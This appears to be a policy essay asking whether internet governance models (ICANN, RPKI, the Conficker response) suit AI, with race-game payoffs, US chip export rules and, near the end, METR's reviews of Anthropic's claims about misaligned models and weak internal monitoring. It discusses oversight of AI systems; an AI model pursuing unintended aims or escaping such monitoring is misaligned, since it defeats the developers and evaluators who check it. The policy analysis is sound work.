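Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, concludes that open battles over internet governance between democracies and Russia and China appear to be fading. She credits the end of American supervision of ICANN in 2016, which removed the complaint that one government controlled the internet. She managed that transition as a senior US official, so she is judging her own work, and she was writing a week before the conference closed. Her explanation makes sense for the root zone, but it fits the quarrel over the ITRs less well, because that quarrel began over telephone payments and sanctions as well as ICANN, and states were still submitting rival proposals about the ITRs in November 2026.

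## Do the conditions that made the model work hold for AI?

Five conditions helped the internet's institutions survive the disputes in Geneva, Tunis and Dubai. Networks needed to connect with one another, and they all relied on a single list. The institutions had narrow mandates, and engineers had built most of them before governments took much interest. The United States, the dominant state, was willing to give up its control. For AI, the first condition holds only for some software that has to work together. The others hold weakly or not at all, though the founders of a new AI body could give it a narrow mandate.

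Some supporters of the precedent give more weight to the design of the institutions. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a success for "polycentric" governance, in which many decision-making centres share the work. It matches ICANN to principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that manage common resources, such as clear roles, a say for people affected by the rules, monitoring, and penalties that start mild. ICANN has most of these on paper, although its periodic community reviews are on hold. But a well-designed institution may also succeed because its members wanted to agree anyway. One way to tell whether the design made the difference is to look at what happens to someone who leaves.

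### Two networks choosing a root

Suppose two networks each have to choose a root zone, and each gets a payoff of 10 if they choose the same one and 2 if they don't. (These payoffs are assumed, as are those for the two developers below.) A network that leaves a shared root lowers its own payoff from 10 to 2, so it has no reason to leave, and the other network has no need to monitor it.

In *Coordination and collaboration*, an article on why self-interested states set up common rules, Stein (1982) calls this kind of agreement self-enforcing. The root zone meets his strict definition, which requires that breaking the agreement cause an immediate loss, and that the loss come from the break itself rather than from retaliation.

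Networks that all want one list can still disagree about who should run it. Suppose root A is worth 10 to the first network and 6 to the second, while root B is worth 6 and 10. Both networks prefer either root to a split, but they will argue about which to use. Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, found that disputes over international communications often looked like this. All states would have been worse off without institutions, but many different arrangements would have benefited everyone, and bargaining power mostly decided which one they got. The root zone before 2016 fits this pattern rather well. Governments complained at Tunis about American supervision of the root but kept using it.

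Krasner also noted that states agreed on common rules for the radio spectrum, because no state could prevent interference alone. They failed to agree on rules for observing the earth by satellite, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. Training a powerful AI model looks more like the satellite case, since a state with enough chips and engineers can do it without anyone else's agreement.

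Rival AI models have little need to be compatible. A customer can use two chatbots that have nothing in common, and neither developer loses anything. Chris McElroy, a web consultant who has taken part in several internet governance groups, asked in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* (2026) whether AI needs an "IETF for Weights" if the big developers can do without common standards. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.) The models themselves probably don't need one.

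AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, are different because they have to connect to other companies' tools and data, and sometimes to each other. Bucknall and colleagues compare the IETF with the Agentic AI Foundation, which they describe as the dominant body for agent protocols. A company whose agents use a private protocol can reach fewer services, so it has a reason to adopt the common one voluntarily, as networks did with TCP/IP. The internet precedent applies most directly to this part of AI, but a protocol for exchanging messages doesn't give developers a reason to hold back a model that might be dangerous.

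### Two developers choosing whether to race

Now suppose two AI developers each choose between restraint, such as months of extra safety testing, and racing ahead. Each cell of the table lists the first developer's assumed payoff first.

| | Second developer shows restraint | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer shows restraint** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **First developer races** | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

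If the second developer holds back, the first gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. The first does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for the second, so both race and each gets 3 instead of 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a cooperation problem. Stein calls the solution "collaboration" and argues that it needs formal arrangements to detect cheating and ensure that members comply.

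Repetition can help. Suppose the developers face the same choice every three months, and each promises to race forever once it catches the other cheating. Let *d* be the discount factor, meaning how much a developer values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Lasting restraint is then worth 8/(1 − *d*). If the other side notices cheating after one round, the cheater gets 10 once and 3 from then on, which is worth 10 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

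8 ≥ 10(1 − *d*) + 3*d*, which means *d* ≥ 2/7, or about 0.29.

Even quite impatient developers could keep that agreement. But if the other side takes four rounds to notice, the cheater collects 10 four times before the punishment begins. The condition becomes

8 ≥ 10(1 − *d*⁴) + 3*d*⁴, which means *d*⁴ ≥ 2/7, or *d* ≥ about 0.73.

For a developer with a discount factor of 0.5, restraint is worth 16. Cheating is worth 13 if the other side notices after one round and about 19 if it notices after four, so the developer would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second.

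The discount factor also has to account for the chance that there will be no next round. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 that sees a 30% chance of each round being the last should act as if its discount factor were 0.63. That is high enough if detection takes one round, but too low if it takes four.

Stein doubted that repetition would often sustain restraint between states. Repetition helps only if play continues indefinitely, but states can disappear, and the stakes are usually so high that states fear exploitation too much to cooperate. If the players know which round is the last, each does better by cheating in it because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. An AI system that gave its owner lasting dominance would create such a last round. By Stein's strict definition, even a successful repeated agreement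 isn't self-enforcing, because it relies on the other side noticing cheating and responding, which the root zone never needed.

### If nobody wants to race alone

The table assumes that a developer does best by racing while the other holds back, which some researchers think is wrong for the most dangerous kind of AI. Suppose the risk of disaster cuts the lone racer's payoff from 10 to 6 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A developer that expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back too, since it gets 8 instead of 6. But if it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing, since it gets 3 instead of 1.

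If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have this structure. Such a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But then the losing side might attack before the winner finished. The system would also have to improve very quickly, which would make it harder to control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood these risks would hold back if it believed its rival was doing the same.

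In their illustrative example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could miss many violations and still be useful. They expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide as long as it needs enormous data centres, though they say better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look so similar.

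The same paper gives an example of how easily such trust could fail. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned mainly with its own survival would go ahead and build one. To prevent that, an agreement would have to lower the 20% estimate to below 10%.

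In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when pausing would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on expert surveys. The outcome depends most on how bad the states think losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

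For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give two thresholds for how bad a loss of control looks relative to how good a safe win looks. Below a ratio of about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing no longer makes victory as likely. If one state is far ahead, it may also pause while the other races to catch up.

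Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause may be closer than people commonly assume, because experts, the public and governments have become more worried. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but the optimistic conclusion relies on reading open letters, opinion polls and summit declarations as signs of what governments would give up. In the model, each state also chooses only once and behaves like a single person. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would leave less room for a pause.

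If Katzke and Futerman are right, governing AI requires less policing than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. But it still requires evidence that rivals are holding back, which the internet's institutions never had to provide. Stein mentions "assurance regimes" of this kind and gives extradition treaties as an example.

### Does AI have anything like the root zone?

Mark Datysgeld, replying to McElroy on CircleID, said that AI has no equivalent of the root that a company or government could capture. Anyone can copy the weights of an openly published model, retrain it, run it on their own machines and "route around policy choices". He said open models can already do a wide range of legal and illegal work on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Governments could still put pressure on the supply of computing power, the big distribution platforms and companies that have to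 comply with regulations, but Datysgeld thought this would mostly affect who could operate at scale.

Alejandro Pisanty, a chemistry professor in Mexico and longtime participant in internet governance, was a little more cautious. In a mailing-list discussion that Crépin-Leblond (2026) started, he wrote that AI has no central point of control or coordination "(not yet at least!)".

Advanced chips are the nearest candidate. Developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable models, and the United States claims authority over exports of the leading designs, even between two foreign countries. But chips differ from the root zone in ways that matter for governance:

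- Using the root zone doesn't use it up. A new entry for one country takes nothing from another, whereas a chip in one company's data centre is unavailable to its competitors.
- Cutting someone off from the root also hurts the people who want to reach them. Denying chips to a rival costs the seller some income, but may be a strategic gain for the seller's government.
- Resolvers have to keep going back to the root. A chip goes on working for years after the sale, whatever the exporting government later decides.

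The first two differences give a state more reason to use its power over chips than it had to use its power over the root. The third makes that power less complete, which may be why the United States has begun to control what happens to chips after they leave the country.

### A state that is tightening its control

The US Commerce Department was in charge in both cases. In 2016 its telecommunications agency let the ICANN contract lapse and gave up its say over the root zone. In November 2026 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended US chip controls to computing that foreign companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, so the government regarded it as a security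 matter.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on a US scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips rated at about 15,800 each. Data centres that operate as a linked system count together, and the rule also applies if an owner starts serving such customers after buying the chips.

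Operators that were already selling this much computing power to the listed companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. The government said it added these five countries because of the risk of diversion.

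This was a large change in American policy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 the US government had treated the sale of cloud computing as outside its export controls. A Chinese company that couldn't import certain chips could therefore rent time on them in another country. The new rule applies to the data centre through the licence for the chips, without treating every rental as an export.

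The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licenses to export H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. The November rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. But Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". None of these changes gave any authority to an international or multistakeholder body.

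The United States gave up control of the root in 2016 because that control brought it resentment and little usable power. Control over chips lets the United States slow down a rival, so it has much less reason to give that up. That might change if other countries could make comparable chips, but the United States would then have little control left to hand over.

The current US government also objects in principle to global governance of AI. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Wolfgang Kleinwächter's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* (CircleID, 2026).

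A dominant state could offer a promise of restraint, which is less than a handover. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to trample them. The paper concludes that this would be hard, though perhaps possible, if the adversaries are sure that the United States will get such a lead and wants to use it. The prospects are better if they are uncertain, which the paper considers more realistic. China may be hard to convince because its companies have just lost easy access to rented American chips.

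### Narrow mandates

ICANN survived partly because it left most of the internet's problems to others. Sophia Bekele, the critic of ICANN's review process, agrees. She writes in her CircleID reply that ICANN "coordinates the address book" and should not tell people what to write. She doubts that an institution built for such a narrow task could govern a technology that affects jobs, elections and military strategy.

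Kleinwächter, a retired professor who sat on the UN working group that defined internet governance in 2005, would like AI governance to be defined just as broadly, covering legal, economic, cultural and ethical questions as well as technical ones. Pisanty would start by asking which part of AI people mean. He thinks some problems may suit a multistakeholder solution if they are "reasonably well defined and bounded".

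The internet's history favours Pisanty's approach for any body with real power. The broad definition of 2005 came with a forum that makes no decisions, while ICANN and the address registries, whose decisions bind people, kept to names and numbers. An AI body could likewise limit itself to agent protocols or to a common way of reporting accidents. But the disputes that worry people most, such as whether a company should train a more powerful model at all, are hard to reduce to a technical task that governments would happily leave to someone else.

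### The right time, place and people

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and a longtime participant in ICANN, thinks the internet was lucky. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (2026), he borrows a Chinese saying about the right time, place and people. An academic network was turning commercial, the United States government wanted to "spin off" the running of the internet's key resources, and the people involved included pioneers such as Vint Cerf, Bob Kahn and Jon Postel and everyone who argued on the early mailing lists.

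Mok adds that the resources were unusual because each domain name has to be unique, which lets companies charge for it. Part of that money pays for ICANN and the open participation around it. An AI institution would have no such income unless governments or companies agreed to provide it. Pisanty expects AI companies to behave as the tobacco industry did, first denying the problem, then shifting the blame, and accepting the weakest possible regulation only when they fear something worse.

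Mok says people also wanted "one world, one Internet", while hardly anyone wants "one world, one AI". Most users and governments would like more models to choose from. People associate internet sovereignty with shutdowns and fragmentation, but many countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures.

The argument about place needs some qualification because the United States took 18 years to give up control. The "right people" argument is the weakest of the three because it is hard to test. McElroy contrasts the academic and technical community that built the internet with a corporate one in AI. Datysgeld calls that a very American view, because a large share of progress in language models still comes from academic and open research, much of it in China. He attributes this to fierce competition, not kindness, so it may not lead to the power-sharing habits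 that Mok admires.

Pisanty better explains why timing mattered. Engineers built much of internet governance "under the radar for many governments", so they could test their arrangements and settle on common ones by about 2000. By the time politicians got heavily involved, at the World Summit, the institutions already worked. Politicians got involved earlier with AI. Pisanty describes American policy as deregulation combined with treating AI as a national security issue, sees something similar in China by different means, and finds that approaches around the world vary more than they ever did for the internet. Any new body would have to prove itself while governments were already fighting over AI.

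Maarten Botterman, who also took part in the discussion that Crépin-Leblond started, thinks two lessons still apply: AI crosses borders as the internet does, and governing it has to involve every group that bears some responsibility for it. But he says AI is developing much faster than the early internet did, and he expects governments to find it harder to agree. Bekele reminded Mok that in 2024 he had called ICANN a "potential model" for AI. Mok still wants bottom-up decisions and less power for big companies and governments, but says the way to achieve them will have to be specific to AI.

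### Risk and autonomy

Kleinwächter is more hopeful about the precedent, but in a statement to a UN consultation on 23 April 2026 he named two differences between AI and the internet. The first is risk. Twenty-five years ago, he said, people saw the internet mainly as an opportunity. Its dangers mostly concerned the technical security of networks, and engineers could safely handle daily operations. He considers the dangers of AI larger and political, so he thinks it needs rules "much more than Internet Governance". He cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a car, which needs brakes and a steering wheel.

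Kleinwächter also insists that AI governance has to be multistakeholder because no single group can manage it. His car example supports this only weakly. Manufacturers and safety groups may advise on the rules for brakes, but governments adopt the rules and can punish companies that ignore them. If AI needs rules like these, nongovernmental groups would be closer to the advisers in a multilateral system than to the participants in ICANN.

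The second difference is autonomy. On the internet, an organisation was always responsible for the servers and registries, even when some steps were automatic. An autonomous weapon might identify a person by face recognition and decide to kill them, and Kleinwächter wants a human to take part in any such decision. His moral argument is strong, but armies buy and use these weapons, and no internet body has ever had authority over an army. Mok points to the same gap when he asks why people worry so much about holding model developers responsible and so little about governments and their militaries.

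Autonomy makes it harder to assign responsibility in ordinary business too. When a registry changes a domain record, its contract with ICANN sets out who is responsible for the change. With AI agents, someone has to decide in advance whether the developer or the user is responsible when an agent does something neither asked for. An agent protocol could help by recording whose agent acted and on whose instructions, but courts and legislators would still have to decide who pays for the damage.

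## Can a distributed model handle security threats?

No central agency is in charge of the internet's security. When someone diverts traffic or infects millions of computers, network operators, software companies and volunteers usually respond first, and governments get involved later, if at all. The people who run the internet have often contained attacks quickly, but they have no power to arrest attackers and have had much less success in persuading everyone to take precautions.

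### How Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the blocks of addresses it can reach to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcements on. BGP has no built-in way to check that the network that first makes an announcement holds those addresses.

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom was trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan. It announced a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses, and its provider, PCCW Global, forwarded the announcement to the rest of the internet, as RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* recounts. YouTube was announcing a route to a range of 1,024 addresses that included those 256. Routers prefer the more specific of two routes, so YouTube traffic from all over the world began to go to Pakistan.

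YouTube used routers' preference for more specific routes to get its traffic back. After 80 minutes it announced the same 256 addresses as Pakistan Telecom, and eleven minutes later it announced them as two blocks of 128, which were more specific than Pakistan Telecom's single block. PCCW then withdrew the false route. According to Refice's *YouTube (Prefix) Hijacking*, the outage began at 18:47 UTC and traffic returned to normal at 21:03.

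Engineers were discussing the problem on a public mailing list while it was still happening. In the thread *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008), one proposed rejecting every route that passed through Pakistan Telecom until it fixed the error and explained how it would prevent another. Another suspected badly written filters at Pakistan Telecom and its provider, rather than any malice beyond the intended national block. The engineers didn't need permission from a court or a UN agency to protect their own networks.

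CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls the underlying weakness "transitive trust". PCCW trusted its customer and other networks trusted PCCW, so one bad announcement could spread everywhere. A provider can prevent this by limiting which announcements it accepts from each customer, but in 2008 nothing required PCCW to do so.

### Signed routes

The main technical remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of an address block signs a record that names the network allowed to announce it and limits how specific the announcement may be. Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive. Networks that filter drop an announcement if the wrong network made it or if it is too specific. If no record exists, they accept the announcement as before. If YouTube had signed a suitable record and PCCW had filtered, Pakistan Telecom's mistake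 would have gone no further than PCCW.

*RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that signed records covered most IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024. By February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes had a valid record, 37.7% had none and 2.0% conflicted with one, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). In Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*, the valid share ranges from 52.5% in North America to 74.1% in Europe and the Middle East. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites a July 2026 count of 67%, but that count uses different data and combines IPv4 and IPv6.

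These figures show how many routes have a signed record, but they are little evidence of how many networks check those records. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) treats signing and filtering as separate questions, and the incentives for them differ. Signing takes fairly few resources, but it protects the address holder only if other networks filter. A network that filters has to maintain the system and may drop a customer's legitimate traffic because of someone else's error in a record. Its own users gain some protection, but much of the benefit goes to address holders who pay it nothing.

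Uptake can still be fast when a few large organisations decide to act. Kentik, a network monitoring company, found that address holders in China created records for the vast majority of the country's routes within weeks. A few state-owned carriers dominate the Chinese internet, which probably helped. A large provider that filters out false routes also protects all the smaller networks that depend on it.

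RPKI also fails to catch an attacker who puts the rightful network's number at the start of a false path, because it checks only which network an announcement claims to start from. A newer type of record, ASPA, lets a network list its providers, so that others can recognise a path that conflicts with those lists. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that the number of networks with ASPA records rose from 87 to 556 during 2025. Those 556 equal only about 1% of the 52,661 networks named in the ordinary signed records.

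### Conficker and the 50,000 domains

Conficker was a worm, a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. It appeared on 21 November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft published a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. Many people had not installed the patch, and the worm's author soon had millions of infected machines that might follow remote commands. The main account of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security. It relies heavily on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also corrected the draft, so it is unlikely to be overly critical of them.

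The malware's author needed a way to send commands that defenders could not cut off by seizing one website. Every infected computer therefore calculated the same list of 250 new domain names each day and tried to contact them, so the author had to register only one to send an update. But researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate the names in advance and register or block them first.

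Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, domain registries and ICANN worked together to do this, with no official sponsor or formal structure. In late February 2009, researchers found a new version of Conficker. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 names a day under more than 100 top-level domains, many of them country codes. The group had less than three weeks to organise registries around the world. ICANN could only ask the country-code registries to help, yet the review credits their cooperation and ICANN's as the main reason for the group's success.

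The defenders could not safely miss even one name. Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000 names, or 1%, so if the author registered a name they had missed, about 1% of machines would find it that day, or 10,000 out of every million. Those machines could then pass the update on directly, because the new version also let infected computers communicate without using domain names.

The group considers preventing the author from gaining control of the machines its biggest success, and nearly everyone interviewed agreed. That seems a little generous given the review's own chronology. Almost a million computers moved to the new version despite the blocking, and on 7 April the author sent another update that installed fake antivirus software on some of them. The claim is more convincing for the millions of machines that still had the older versions, though nobody knows what the author planned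 to do or whether the publicity had scared the author off.

Members said the group's biggest failure was not cleaning infected computers. A year after the Conficker worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million machines still had its older versions. Cleanup required millions of owners and their internet providers to act, whereas blocking a domain required the help of one registry. Conficker was designed to use few resources, so an owner might notice nothing wrong and see little reason to spend time removing it for the benefit of strangers.

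The group didn't find Conficker's author either, even though Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists this as another key failure. But it was hardly a fair test of the group, because its engineers could trace a program but had no power to search a house or demand bank records.

Trust made the quick response possible. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* calls it a critical element, and many participants already knew one another from private mailing lists whose managers vetted every member. Such groups are hard to enlarge quickly, and volunteers get tired. The review recommended hiring two or three staff to keep track of the work. In an earlier case, the security company FireEye registered domains to keep criminals from regaining control of Srizbi, another network of infected computers. FireEye ran short of money after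 about two weeks, and the criminals got their network back.

### Why states wrote cybercrime treaties

A prosecutor who wants records from a server abroad normally has to ask the other country's authorities, and the provider may delete the records before those authorities answer. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened the first treaty on cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Parties to the treaty agree to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, to have data preserved quickly when another party asks, and to run 24-hour contact points. Around 80 states have joined, including the United States and Japan.

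Russia and China have not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia objected in particular to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, if someone who may lawfully disclose the data consents. It campaigned for a UN treaty instead. The UN General Assembly voted in 2019 to begin work on one, against the wishes of the United States and the European Union, and adopted the text without a vote in December 2024. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. More than 60 states and the European Union signed it there, but the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

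Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a technology industry group that includes Microsoft and Meta opposed the UN convention, mainly because of its scope. The convention provides for states to help one another gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime didn't involve a computer. A government that jails its critics for that long could use it to ask other states for evidence against them. Security researchers also fear that the rules on illegal access could apply to people who probe software to report its flaws.

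The convention's supporters point out that a state may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Iran tried to remove a human rights safeguard from the text but lost the vote by a wide margin. Many developing countries also had no good way to request evidence from abroad and wanted training. Both sides have a case because the same procedure can help catch a fraudster or a dissident, depending on who makes the request. Companies and civil society groups spoke during the negotiations, but only states could vote.

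In all three cases, what people could achieve depended on whose help they needed. Operators who trusted one another acted within hours or weeks. Precautions spread slowly when one party paid and others benefited, as with filtering and cleaning up infected machines. When someone had to compel a suspect or a provider in another country, the work went back to governments, including some that the engineers and civil society groups would not have chosen as partners.

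### Harm that nobody can undo

Much of the internet's security depends on being able to repair things after they break. During the two hours of the YouTube hijacking, a network could try one filter, see that it failed and try another, and the service came back once the false route was gone. Conficker lasted much longer, but owners could still clean infected machines.

Some harms from AI can't be reversed. If thieves steal a model's weights and publish them, the developer can't recall the copies, and fixing a leak won't help the victims of a biological weapon built with a model's advice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. It also distinguishes monitoring, which examines a model's activity afterwards, from barriers, which block an action in advance. Monitoring resembles the way network operators work, but an irreversible threat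 requires a barrier that works the first time.

Security threats are harder to handle when there are many developers. Suppose, for illustration, that five frontier developers each have a 2% chance per year of an accident that harms everyone and can't be reversed. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. By contrast, one careless network on the internet usually leaves most of the others working. The shared risk from AI is an argument for common safety requirements that every developer has to meet, but it doesn't show that only one body should check whether they do.

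### Knowledge that can't go on a mailing list

The engineers who discussed the YouTube hijacking in public gave little away, because knowing that other networks will filter its routes doesn't help a hijacker much. But after defenders announced that they would block the domains Conficker used, its author increased the number of domain names and added direct communication between infected machines. The Rendon Group's review recommends rules for publishing research that consider what an attacker might learn.

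The internet's security specialists spread their work across many organisations, but they were less open than the IETF and chose carefully whom to admit. A similar closed group could share information about AI, such as a way to make several companies' models give instructions for a weapon. Posting that information to an open mailing list would help people who want to misuse the models.

But secrecy removes the main protection that rough consensus offers. At the IETF, an unknown engineer can point out a fault and the group has to respond, whereas in a closed group that engineer never sees the design. Whoever decides who joins a closed group also gains a lot of influence over what counts as a danger. The Conficker group could rely on existing friendships to choose its members, which would be much harder for companies competing to build the most capable models.

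### Inspecting company secrets

Anyone with the right equipment can watch networks announce routes. RIPE NCC reconstructed the YouTube incident from records it had collected itself, without asking Pakistan Telecom for access. But the company that trained a new AI model holds most of the evidence about it. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how the company trained it, how well the company's internal monitoring works, or how its staff use more capable, unreleased models.

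Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows that inspection can be useful, but that its usefulness depends heavily on the terms under which it is done. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

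METR published its next judgement on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed in August that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

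They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A participant in an open forum could have read everything published and still overestimated the monitoring.

The reviewers saw only that internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. But outsiders have to take a lot on trust when the company under review chooses the evidence and can block publication.

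Anthropic had already announced better terms for later work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, it said it had begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have workspace in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

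That exception turned out to be large. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on omitted information. The public learned far more than it otherwise would have, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

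On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A second reader with access to private data thus reached a different view on a question that matters for future precautions.

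In September, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and not independent enough for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Financial auditors with similar ties might have to step aside. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave to METR. The October terms address part of this objection by removing the veto, but METR still can't order the company to stop anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor represents a government that can punish the bank.

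Auditors usually compare a company's records with an accepted standard. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants more of the evidence to be public so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. An open forum could help a great deal by comparing test methods and debating thresholds, while a smaller group checked how a particular company applied them. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, likewise told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

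### States that don't trust each other

Most governments had nothing to gain from the YouTube outage or from Conficker, so their registries and network operators could cooperate without resolving wider disputes. Some researchers suspected that a state was behind Conficker, but they had little evidence, and no government tried to defend the worm. By contrast, AI developers in the United States and China are working on technology that each government wants for its own security.

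In the repeated game between two developers, lasting restraint depended on how quickly each side could detect cheating. An embedded evaluator might speed up detection, but only for people who believe the evaluator. METR is an American nonprofit working inside an American company, and the company can remove the details that a Chinese official would most want to check. The United States would be no more likely to accept a Chinese evaluator's summary if the Chinese developer had redacted the evidence.

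An engineer in Brazil can verify a signed internet route without trusting the government of the country where it starts, because the mathematics is public. There are few comparable ways to prove that a state is showing restraint in AI, so rival states would have to negotiate which sites inspectors could enter, what they could measure and how much they could tell their own governments. An open forum could bring together people who understand the technical choices, but it could not grant a foreign inspector entry to a data centre.

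### Would a central inspector be safer?

Giving a single powerful agency access to everything would create its own security risk, because the secrets of every AI company it inspected would be in one place for thieves to target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got no sensitive information and calls both incidents near misses, but a world inspectorate's files would be far more valuable to attackers.

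An inspector can also become too friendly with a company, or too dependent on a government. If it is the only inspector, nobody else may have enough access to notice. Giving authority to states as a group carries a related danger. Under the UN cybercrime convention, for example, governments that define crime very broadly can use the powers that states created to stop real crimes.

Several overseers can catch each other's mistakes if they work independently. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault. If their results are independent, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But if they all read the same company report, and it leaves out the one document that reveals the fault, the second and third evaluators add almost nothing.

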